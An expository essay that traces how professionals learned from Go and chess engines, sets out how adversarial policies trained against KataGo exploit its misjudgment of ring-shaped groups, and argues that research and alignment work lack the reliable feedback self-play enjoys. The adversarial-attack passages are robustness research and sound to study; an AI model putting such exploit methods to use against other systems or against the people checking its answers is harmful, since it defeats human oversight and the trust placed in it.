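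- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the database had played before. Moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, a memorised continuation should have been of no use. Replies to such departures improved as well.
- New moves came earlier in the game even among those that did not match KataGo's choice.
- The team added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before 2016, so that moves copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

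These results make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole games from the first move. They are weaker evidence against copying shorter sequences. Go players have always memorised *joseki*, standard sequences usually played in one corner, and they can use these even when the rest of the board is new to them. A copied move may also differ from KataGo's choice because the player learned it from another engine, or because KataGo ranks it a close second. Players probably copied some moves and found others themselves, and the study cannot show how much they did of each.

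*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examines 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. It compares play before and after the 2017 release of Leela, the first superhuman Go program that anyone could use. Before the release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards, the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. Players are not allowed to consult engines during professional games, so the improvement reflects what they had learned beforehand.

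Most of the gain came from avoiding bad moves. Players made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistake in a typical game became smaller. Players at every level improved, and weaker players improved most. Younger players gained more than older ones, which Choi and colleagues attribute to younger players being more open to the software and better able to use it.

The gains were largest early in the game. Choi and colleagues argue that players had the most to learn there because, with most of the board empty, they were least sure which moves were good. Better judgment would explain this pattern, but so would copying, because only in the opening do positions recur often enough to be worth memorising. The difference in age doesn't show which explanation is right either, because young players may be quicker both at memorising and at revising old opinions.

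Leela evaluated each move for these players without giving reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest that people can still learn from this by repeatedly comparing their choices with the engine's and adjusting how they evaluate moves. AlphaZero's network learns from its search in a similar way, though from vastly more examples than a professional sees.

### What professionals say about it

In February 2026 the journalist Michelle Kim interviewed leading Korean players for MIT Technology Review. She writes in the article's opening, reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2026), that players now train to reproduce the engine's moves as closely as they can, even where its thinking remains mysterious to them. Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, dislikes the change. He told her that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art. towforce (2026) quotes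 this on a chess forum, along with another top professional, also called Kim, who said the engine seems to think "in a higher dimension". According to the article, neither that professional nor Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, understands all of the engine's moves.

Shin Jin-seo (a different Shin from the researcher) is famous for playing like an engine. He studies with KataGo every morning, rearranging stones to work out why it recommends a move, and has called this "almost like an ascetic practice", according to Live in the Future. The same site reports that 37.5% of his moves in the Korean league match the engine's first choice, compared with 28.5% for the average professional. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* also puts his rate above 37%. If these figures are right, even he chooses a different move more than 60% of the time. Many of those moves must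 lose very little, because several moves are often almost equally good. The size of the loss on each move, which both Go studies used, is therefore a better measure of how much a player has learned from the engine than how often their moves match.

In *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz about a more active way to study. He forms a theory, for instance that a certain order of moves should gain half a point, and tests it on KataGo. If the engine scores it three points lower, he thinks about why. KataGo suits this method because it estimates the margin in points as well as the chance of winning, and players already reason in points. Morse warns against looking at the engine's answers first, because a player who does so cannot form a question. He also finds that weaker players are now far too sure that a move is right if it matches KataGo's choice.

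### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports.

The second game contains both kinds of learning. KataGo invaded a corner early, and Shin Jin-seo steered play into an enormous joseki that professionals know from engines. He could have ended it more simply but chose a complicated variation. The two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. This was recall, and Morse thinks the answers Shin Jin-seo had memorised came from KataGo itself. A memorised sequence can therefore run well beyond move 20, where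 Shin and colleagues had assumed memory would help little.

Before his two-stone handicap match against an AI, Shin Jin-seo said he would avoid fighting. At move 102 he could either connect his stones safely or cut a large white group in two, and he cut. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he said afterwards he had held back many times before that point, and made the cut only because he had enough time left to calculate it. No engine had shown him that position, so he had to judge for himself that the fight was worth the risk, and he won it.

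The match provides little evidence of how players would do without a handicap. According to Morse, KataGo played without the mode that makes it more aggressive when it gives a handicap, and it did not search for moves during its opponent's turn. Shin Jin-seo said he still could not claim to beat it consistently with two stones, and he had never beaten a comparable engine in practice at that handicap. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult for a human player without ten years of learning from engines. If Park is right, a decade of study has made Shin, the best player alive, perhaps one stone stronger, and he still needs a handicap of about two stones.

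Morse attributes the remaining gap to judgment. He thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated better than KataGo in all three games. The trouble came at the end of the calculation, when two very different lines both left Shin ahead by seven to nine points and he could not tell which was better. This is one teacher's impression, and it is hard to reconcile with reports that KataGo can examine about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. It does fit the chess puzzle, in which the grandmaster also foresaw the line, including the rook's move to c5, but misjudged the result.

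### Moves, examples, principles and perception

An engine's moves are the easiest thing to learn from it, but copying them helps only when the same position recurs. Morse thinks professionals now rely on copied moves somewhat less than before, though they still have to memorise sequences like the one in the second game. Before engines, players memorised long joseki and generally completed them. Morse concludes from KataGo's openings that a player can leave any sequence at any moment if something elsewhere on the board matters more.

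That lesson is a principle, because it can be stated in a sentence, applied to openings that no engine has shown the player, and tested. KataGo outputs only moves, winning chances and points, so people inferred the principle by comparing many of those outputs, just as the grandmaster worked out what the pawn on h6 was for. A principle inferred this way can be wrong or too broad, even when the moves that suggested it are excellent. A player can look for such mistakes by applying the principle in a new position and seeing whether KataGo's estimate drops.

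Examples can also change how a player sees a position without producing any principle. Slashdot's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that Fan Hui said his games against AlphaGo made him see Go "completely differently", and that his world ranking rose steeply afterwards. The improvement in moves that differ from KataGo's choice may come partly from this kind of trained perception. It may just as well come from principles the players could state if asked. Neither Go study included that question, and the chess study collected the grandmasters' comments without testing whether their reasons could explain their moves.

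The grandmasters' progress also does not show that AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to put into words, because Schut and colleagues did not test verbal explanations. They chose to teach by example to avoid the errors that a generated explanation might introduce. They could have given half the players a written description along with the puzzles. If those players had done clearly better than the rest, at least part of the concept could be put into words, while no improvement would have been some evidence that the description missed what mattered.

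## Positions where engine judgment fails

Players who study with an engine rely on its estimates, which are nearly always better than their own. AlphaGo's only loss in Seoul was an early, very public case of an engine's estimate being badly wrong.

### Move 78

In the fourth game, on 13 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black and was leading when Lee Sedol played move 78 in the middle of the board. The program's prior for the move was as low as for Move 37, so its search had probably spent little time on it. That would explain why AlphaGo didn't foresee the move, but not why it answered badly, because Lee's stone was already on the board when AlphaGo chose move 79 and the search could start from that position.

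Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87", then explained that the mistake had come at move 79, as 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reports. According to WGBH (2016), he also clarified that when he said AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, he meant only the output of its value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87", eight moves after the mistake. AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned.

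In June 2016 Aja Huang told an audience in the Netherlands that the team had fixed the problem and AlphaGo now kept its lead after move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo also keeps a comfortable lead there. Lee's move apparently won because AlphaGo misjudged what followed, and a better program would not have lost to it. But fixing one position does not show how many similar ones remain.

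### Training an opponent to beat one engine

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions systematically. They trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could query KataGo's network for its output on any position, but could not read the network's internal numbers.

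The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. First, the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy instead of assuming that the opponent would play as the adversary would. The adversary started as a random network playing an early version of KataGo without search, then faced later versions and more search as it began to win.

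The first adversary exploited KataGo's passing at the end of the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. Without search, KataGo passed while such stones were still in its territory, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. KataGo won only 3 of 250 games, although its network estimated its winning chance at above 99.5% after its last move before passing. This weakness looks like a technicality, and Wang and colleagues removed it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then repeated the attack, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness.

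### The ring

The second adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones join up into a ring, and the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In the simplified sketch below, B is KataGo and W is the adversary:

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  .  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

The black ring and the white group inside it share their last liberty, the empty point in the middle. If Black plays there, he captures five stones and the ring escapes. If White plays there first, she captures all fourteen stones of the ring. In real games the ring is larger and its fate is usually settled several moves before the capture, but the defence is similar, because the player with the ring has to capture the group inside in time.

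In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10 because the adversary's opening was poor. The adversary started the inner group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before the capture, often one move before.

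The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a setting the team estimates is much stronger than any human player. Even with 10 million simulations a move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. More search does help. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a correct move in eight of ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win. But in five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

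The adversary otherwise plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. Its wins therefore show a specific gap in KataGo's judgment.

Small changes to a position show that the ring itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues changed a stone or two to break a ring without affecting the best move or which groups were safe, and many KataGo networks' estimates changed dramatically. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, did the same on an 11-by-11 board with an engine they had trained. Black was winning, but the engine gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

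### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest on the KGS server at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones. A professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anybody. Shin Jin-seo lost a game to KataGo even when he started with two extra stones. The versions and settings differed, but that cannot account for such a gap. Pelrine won by steering the game into positions he knew KataGo misjudged.

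Other engines share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other engines trained by self-play, though even the best human players almost never beat these engines. Other people have since used the same method to beat several engines by hand.

Nobody can yet state everything that KataGo responds to in a position, but its worst known mistake, which Pelrine exploited, is easy to put into words. KataGo overlooks the danger to a group that forms a ring.

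### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon almost never lost to the original adversary. One updated network beat it in all 50 games while using only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring.

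Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, each against the other's latest version. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives each version's results against adversaries trained to beat it.

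| Version attacked | Defence | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions for 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions for a year | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions for 17 months | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions for 17 months | 65,536 | 56% |
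| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer engine | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries also differed, so the rising figures for KataGo do not show that it got worse. All the adversaries in the table used rings. Another adversary, not in the table, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network in a new way, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, but this worked well only when KataGo did little searching.

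The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games when the engine used 512 simulations a move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Every defended engine could still be beaten, though, and Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would find the right defensive moves almost every time. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt with an enlarged ring.

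Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a possible shortcut that doesn't require training an adversary. It searches for varied situations where an agent fails. A method like this might give defenders more examples, but in Go it would need to find traps that take a hundred moves to build.

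### Why self-play leaves the error alone

The self-play loop trains the value network to reduce its average squared error over the positions its own games reach. If *d(s)* is the share of training positions that are of type *s*, the error that training tries to reduce is

Σ_s d(s) · (average of (z − v)² over positions of type s),

where *z* is the result and *v* the network's prediction. An error in a rare type of position hardly affects this sum, however large it is. Suppose that doomed rings make up one training position in a million, and that the network predicts 0.98 (near-certain victory) when the result is −1. The squared error is about 3.9, close to the maximum of 4, but it adds only 0.000004 to the sum. If rings made up 0.08% of positions, the same error would add 0.003, or 800 times as much.

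Self-play normally corrects overconfidence, because a program that overestimates a group's safety loses the group, and training then lowers the estimate. This requires an opponent who attacks the group. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, which also rates the ring as safe, so it has no reason to attack. Setting up the trap would also take dozens of moves that the network rates as bad. The random noise in training occasionally makes the program try an odd move, but it is very unlikely to produce such a plan in full.

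Two observations support this explanation. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer engine throughout its training and found that the weakness appeared early and showed no sign of going away as the engine got stronger. The same engine lost a game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult corner sequence. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this sequence until Wu added positions from it to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues had left those positions out of their engine's training.

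But lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation. During the nine rounds, 18% of the engine's training games were against an adversary that built rings, and the engine still failed when the ring or the group inside it changed slightly. A beginner who has lost to one ring can recognise the next, whatever its size. Wu has suggested that these networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer failed too, so the usual type of network is probably not the cause, but Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the cause is self-play or neural networks more generally.

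### How far "superhuman" extends

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post explaining the attack, argues that it refutes the usual description of these engines as superhuman. KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it wins nearly every ordinary game against the best people, but it does not judge every kind of position at least as well as a competent person. The argument about research starts from the claim that engines judge positions better than the best experts, and the evidence for that claim therefore covers only positions similar to those the engines trained on.

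The engines can also play well without a general understanding of the game. Every beginner learns that a group with no liberties is removed from the board, whatever its shape. KataGo's judgments agree with this rule so often that millions of ordinary games would not reveal that they differ from it. The probes of AlphaZero's chess network have a similar limitation, because they measured average accuracy on positions from human games.

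KataGo's confidence can't be used to detect these mistakes, since it is above 99% in lost positions as well as won ones. If a player says that a group is safe because it has two eyes, others can check that reason and object if one of the eyes is false. KataGo's winning chance can't be checked this way. Its network also predicts who will own each point, but that prediction would presumably show the ring as safe. Somebody who already suspected the ring could spot the mistake there, but the prediction itself would give them no reason to suspect it.

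Human experts have blind spots too. Professionals rejected fifth-line shoulder hits for generations, and an adversary that could play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a professional would probably find worse ones. But a real professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo remains vulnerable to the same trap until somebody retrains it. Tseng and colleagues suggest building engines that keep learning while opponents probe them, which would remove some of this difference.

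A stronger defence of the engines is that these positions almost never arise in ordinary play. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they did. The flaw does little harm to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But some gaps do matter in ordinary games. Lee Sedol found one with move 78 and Ryan Li found another with the Flying Dagger, both without help from an adversary program.

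## What the games supplied and research lacks

When Lee Sedol and Ryan Li found gaps in their opponents' judgment, they had proof within hours, because each game ended with a winner. A researcher who picks a poor problem may need years to find out, and may never know for certain. Psychologists who study human experts have found that such differences in feedback matter a great deal, and that practice produces good judgment in some professions but mostly confidence in others.

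### When practice produces good judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked what separates the two kinds of profession. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. But they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick, unambiguous feedback, to learn those cues.

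People can feel confident in their judgment even when these conditions are not met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance there, but he remained just as confident in them.

The expert doesn't need to be able to explain the judgment either. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but could not at first say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a course for new nurses around these cues. Kahneman and Klein hold that the cues behind any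 skilled intuition must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert doesn't know what they are. If they are right, no skilled judgment is strictly impossible to put into words, unless the full list of cues would be too long for anyone to use.

Go and chess meet both conditions about as well as any activity can, but research is harder to place. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists physicists, mathematicians and astronomers with chess masters among people who have real expertise, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly despite long experience. But Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are expert at some parts of their work and not others. A physicist may be excellent at spotting an error in a derivation, which she can check within the hour, and poor at guessing which topic will matter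 in ten years.

In an early study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various realistic studies. The experts followed their intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules for calculating the answer. Choosing a sample size is part of designing an experiment, so it belongs to research taste, and years of practice had not taught these people to do it well.

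The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if the feedback is absent or biased, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Weather forecasters work in a kind environment because they soon see whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of a wicked one, in which an early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that a patient would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

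In research, a judgment can help produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. If a famous scientist says that a topic will be important, students and money move to it, and it produces more results than it otherwise would have. A funder who turns down a proposal because it seems hopeless will probably never see it succeed.

### Six conditions

The self-play loop relied on six conditions that Go and chess meet almost perfectly.

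| Condition | Go and chess | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | A program can compute the result of any move | Somebody has to run the experiment |
| Free resets | The search can return to a position as often as it likes | Some computer experiments can restart; most projects happen once |
| Cheap trials | About 19 games of Go a second | Days to years per project |
| A certain and prompt result | The rules decide it when the game ends | Experts dispute it, sometimes for years |
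| A fixed set of moves | 362 in Go, 4,672 entries in AlphaZero's chess policy | No complete list exists |
| An opponent that improves at the learner's pace | The program plays itself | Problems do not get easier for beginners |

Exact rules matter most, because the search depends on them. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game, and perfect knowledge of the rules comes first. They describe their method as most directly applicable to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. A chemist who wonders what would happen at twice the temperature has no such rules to consult. She can estimate the answer, but she still needs laboratory experiments because her estimates can be wrong.

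AlphaGo Zero could reset the game at will, so before each move it went back to the same position 1,600 times to follow different lines. Some research allows this too, as when a machine-learning team saves a half-trained network and continues its training in ten different ways. But researchers cannot return a clinical trial to the day it enrolled its patients, and a scientist who has spent three years on one topic cannot get back the time and money to learn what another would have yielded.

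The lack of a fixed set of moves is probably the least serious difference between research and the games. AlphaGo Zero's policy has one entry for each point on the board and one for passing, so training can compare every option with every other. Nobody could list all possible experiments, instruments and definitions. But a language model can propose any experiment that can be described in words, and a search could compare a sample of its proposals, although it would be difficult to find out which was best.

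An opponent of equal strength keeps the results informative. If a learner succeeds with probability *p*, the result of one trial carries on average

−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and only about 0.08 bits when *p* is 1%. A beginner who attempted nothing but famous open problems would fail almost every time and learn little from each failure. Self-play keeps *p* near 50% automatically, whereas in research a supervisor has to do it by finding projects that a student has a fair chance of finishing.

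Research does have one advantage over self-play. A well-run experiment can expose a mistake that a researcher and all her colleagues share, because its outcome does not depend on what they believe. KataGo could go on overlooking rings of stones that were bound to be captured, because its training opponent overlooked them too.

### The price of a trial

Suppose a player wins half of its games, and its developers want to know whether a change has raised that to 55%. By the usual standard, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of trials they need is

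n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the two risks. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about 40 seconds. A researcher who finished five projects a year, which is a lot, would need 156 years.

DeepMind tested each new network in 400 games against the old one, with a pass mark of 55%. A network no better than the old one would pass about one time in fifty, but the test would also reject about half of the networks whose true win rate was 55%. DeepMind could tolerate missing that many improvements because another candidate soon arrived.

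A researcher comparing two strategies for doing research would need even more trials. Two Go programs can play each other, so one series of games can show which is better, and equally strong programs would each be expected to win 50%. Because research strategies don't compete directly, the researcher would have to estimate the success rate of each separately. Telling 55% from 50% would then take roughly 1,600 projects with each strategy.

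Experience can teach a researcher that one approach is far better than another, because large differences are much easier to notice. Telling a 70% success rate from 50% takes only 47 trials, and a busy researcher might complete that many in ten years. But an engine can also accumulate improvements too small for anyone to detect in a single career.

Machines could make many more attempts than people, at a price. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of small machine-learning research tasks, report that an attempt by their best model cost $282 on average, with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU (a chip for training neural networks). One attempt for each of the games in AlphaGo Zero's first run would come to

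4.9 million × $282 ≈ $1.4 billion, and
4.9 million × 40 = 196 million GPU-hours.

The second figure is an upper limit, because an attempt can stop early. A hundred thousand GPUs could supply that much GPU time in about 82 days.

A large technology company could pay that bill, so cost alone does not rule out training on millions of research attempts. But AlphaGo Zero also looked ahead before every move. If a system made ten decisions in each attempt and tested ten options per decision by carrying each option through to the end, the cost could rise a hundredfold, to about $140 billion. These tasks are also cheaper than most research, because each fits on a single chip and a program scores the result.

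On the other hand, the cost could be lower, because nobody would now start from random play, as AlphaGo Zero did. A language model has already learned a great deal from human writing and should need far fewer attempts. Nobody knows how many fewer, so the $1.4 billion is a rough indication of scale rather than a forecast.

### Reviewers disagree

Slow feedback would still be useful if it were accurate. In machine learning, the closest thing to a win within months is acceptance by a leading conference, and the organisers of one, NeurIPS, have twice measured how reliable its acceptance decisions are. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment, which they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that decided independently. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*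 (2023) reports on a larger repeat in 2021.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | about 36% | about 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | about 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but each would have replaced about half of the other's accepted papers. Much of their agreement was on rejections. In 2014 they agreed on 101 rejections and only 22 acceptances. They disagreed slightly less in 2021, when the conference was about five times as large. The figures therefore don't support the claim in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), which cites the 2021 experiment as evidence that arbitrariness grows with the size of the conference.

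Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the individual scores. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gave to paper *i* as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij,

where *f* is the quality on which all the reviewers agree, *b* is how generous or severe the reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they corrected for generosity, half of the remaining variation was therefore opinion that other reviewers did not share. Authors are not much more consistent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* notes that co-authors disagree about a third of the time on which of their joint papers is better.

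Noise alone would not prevent a system from learning, because averaging over many results removes it. AlphaGo Zero's value network also learned from noisy results. But research does not produce enough results for this, and averaging cannot remove an error that the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. The committees' decisions would be perfectly consistent but wrong, and a system trained on them would learn to add references.

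Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with the papers' later citations. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests this is probably because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which left little variation to correlate with citations. Among rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22. Citations may be a poor measure, but reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, which is the ability a researcher with taste needs more.

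### Missing outcomes and moving standards

Reviewers at least have a finished paper to judge. Someone choosing a project has to judge it before it exists, and a project that nobody starts leaves no outcome to learn from. Rejected papers can still leave one. For example, Cortes and Lawrence found where 680 papers, about half of those the 2014 conference rejected, eventually appeared. But somebody had already believed in these projects enough to complete them.

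The random noise in AlphaGo Zero's training addressed this problem by producing results even for some moves with low priors. A funder could get similar information by backing a few rejected proposals at random and tracking their results. It would have to pay for many failures, each costing more than a move in a practice game.

A win at Go means the same thing throughout training, but the standard of success in research also changes over time. In 2001, a better formula for influence would have counted as progress in computer Go, and several groups were working on one. Fifteen years later, AlphaGo had made most of that work irrelevant to building a strong program. Reviewers who praised such a formula in 2001 were right about its quality at the time, but a system trained on their praise would have learned to prefer an approach that later became obsolete.

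Machines can judge better than people even when the signal is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. They did best on noisy problems because they used weak cues more consistently than people did. So a machine might beat experienced researchers at choosing projects while still being wrong much of the time. But such formulas need a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and fairly stable conditions, and research is short of all three.

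### Knowledge that belongs to a community

AlphaGo Zero learned alone, but the sociologist Harry Collins has argued that scientists do not, and that some of what they know belongs to their community rather than to any one member. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, then a new kind of gas laser. Detailed descriptions were in print, yet he found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Often neither group knew which detail had made the difference.

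Collins later distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Some is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down or because people keep it secret. Some depends on the human body, as in Polanyi's example of balancing on a bicycle. He thinks collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to give to a machine. For example, riding a bicycle in traffic requires knowing what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time. A cyclist learns this by riding in traffic and could not learn it by practising in an empty car park.

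Research taste plausibly includes a good deal of knowledge about a field's researchers, such as which results they trust, which questions they consider settled and what would surprise them. If so, self-play is the wrong kind of practice for learning that part of research taste, however many trials it allows.

Professional Go players developed their corner sequences together over centuries, and few could have discovered them alone. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of them in three days by playing only against itself, so a learner can sometimes find a community's knowledge without the community's help. But the rules of Go determined who won those games, and no community had to agree on the result. When success depends partly on how a community reacts, a learner cut off from that community can't find out whether it succeeded.

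Language models have some access to what research communities know, because they learn from a vast amount of what those communities have written. Written descriptions were not enough for the laser builders. But building a laser is a physical skill, whereas machine learning researchers can share the exact code of an experiment, so the gap between what they do and what they write down may be smaller.

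### Why alignment research is harder still

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that exist yet. Researchers can test a method only on the models they have, and success on those models does not establish that it will work on stronger ones.

This is a wicked environment in a sense that Hogarth and colleagues later made precise. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) quotes their distinction between the setting where people acquire information and the setting where they apply it. The environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. An alignment researcher may get rapid and perfectly accurate feedback on a current model and still develop the wrong intuitions. For instance, a method that relies on people checking a model's answers may work well until a model produces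 answers that people can't check.

After attempts to repair KataGo, its defence against rings looked complete until Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further. They could discover the remaining weakness because a stronger attacker was available and a lost game of Go harms nobody. A serious failure in a much stronger AI system might do damage that nobody could undo, so researchers cannot count on being able to fail and try again where they would most need to.

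Alignment researchers do get some relevant feedback. Each generation of models is stronger than the last, so they can check whether a method that worked three years ago still works and how its results have changed. But each generation is only one trial and differs from the previous one in many ways, and a trend that has held for several generations could still break at the next.

### Learning from the world without a simulator

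Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a machine can learn from experience without anything like the rules of Go. Much of the contrast between games and research assumes that it can't. Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They admit that programs like AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones. They think that language models, which can already act on computers and discuss almost anything, now make that move possible.

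Developers often train a model on an expert's opinion of its answers, given before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained this way cannot learn to prefer an idea that the expert underrates. AlphaGo's first policy had the same problem with Move 37. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions. A system that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength, and one that gives health advice could learn from its user's sleep and heart rate. Such a system would keep learning for years instead of treating each conversation separately, and it could build its own model of the world to predict the effects of its actions.

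DeepMind had already shown that a search does not need to be given the rules. MuZero, announced in 2019, plans with a learned model of the game and plays Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero. A scientist's picture of how an experiment will turn out is a learned model in the same sense. But MuZero learned its model from millions of games in an exact simulator, which also supplied the result of each game. Its success therefore leaves open whether such a system could be trained without certain and easily obtained results.

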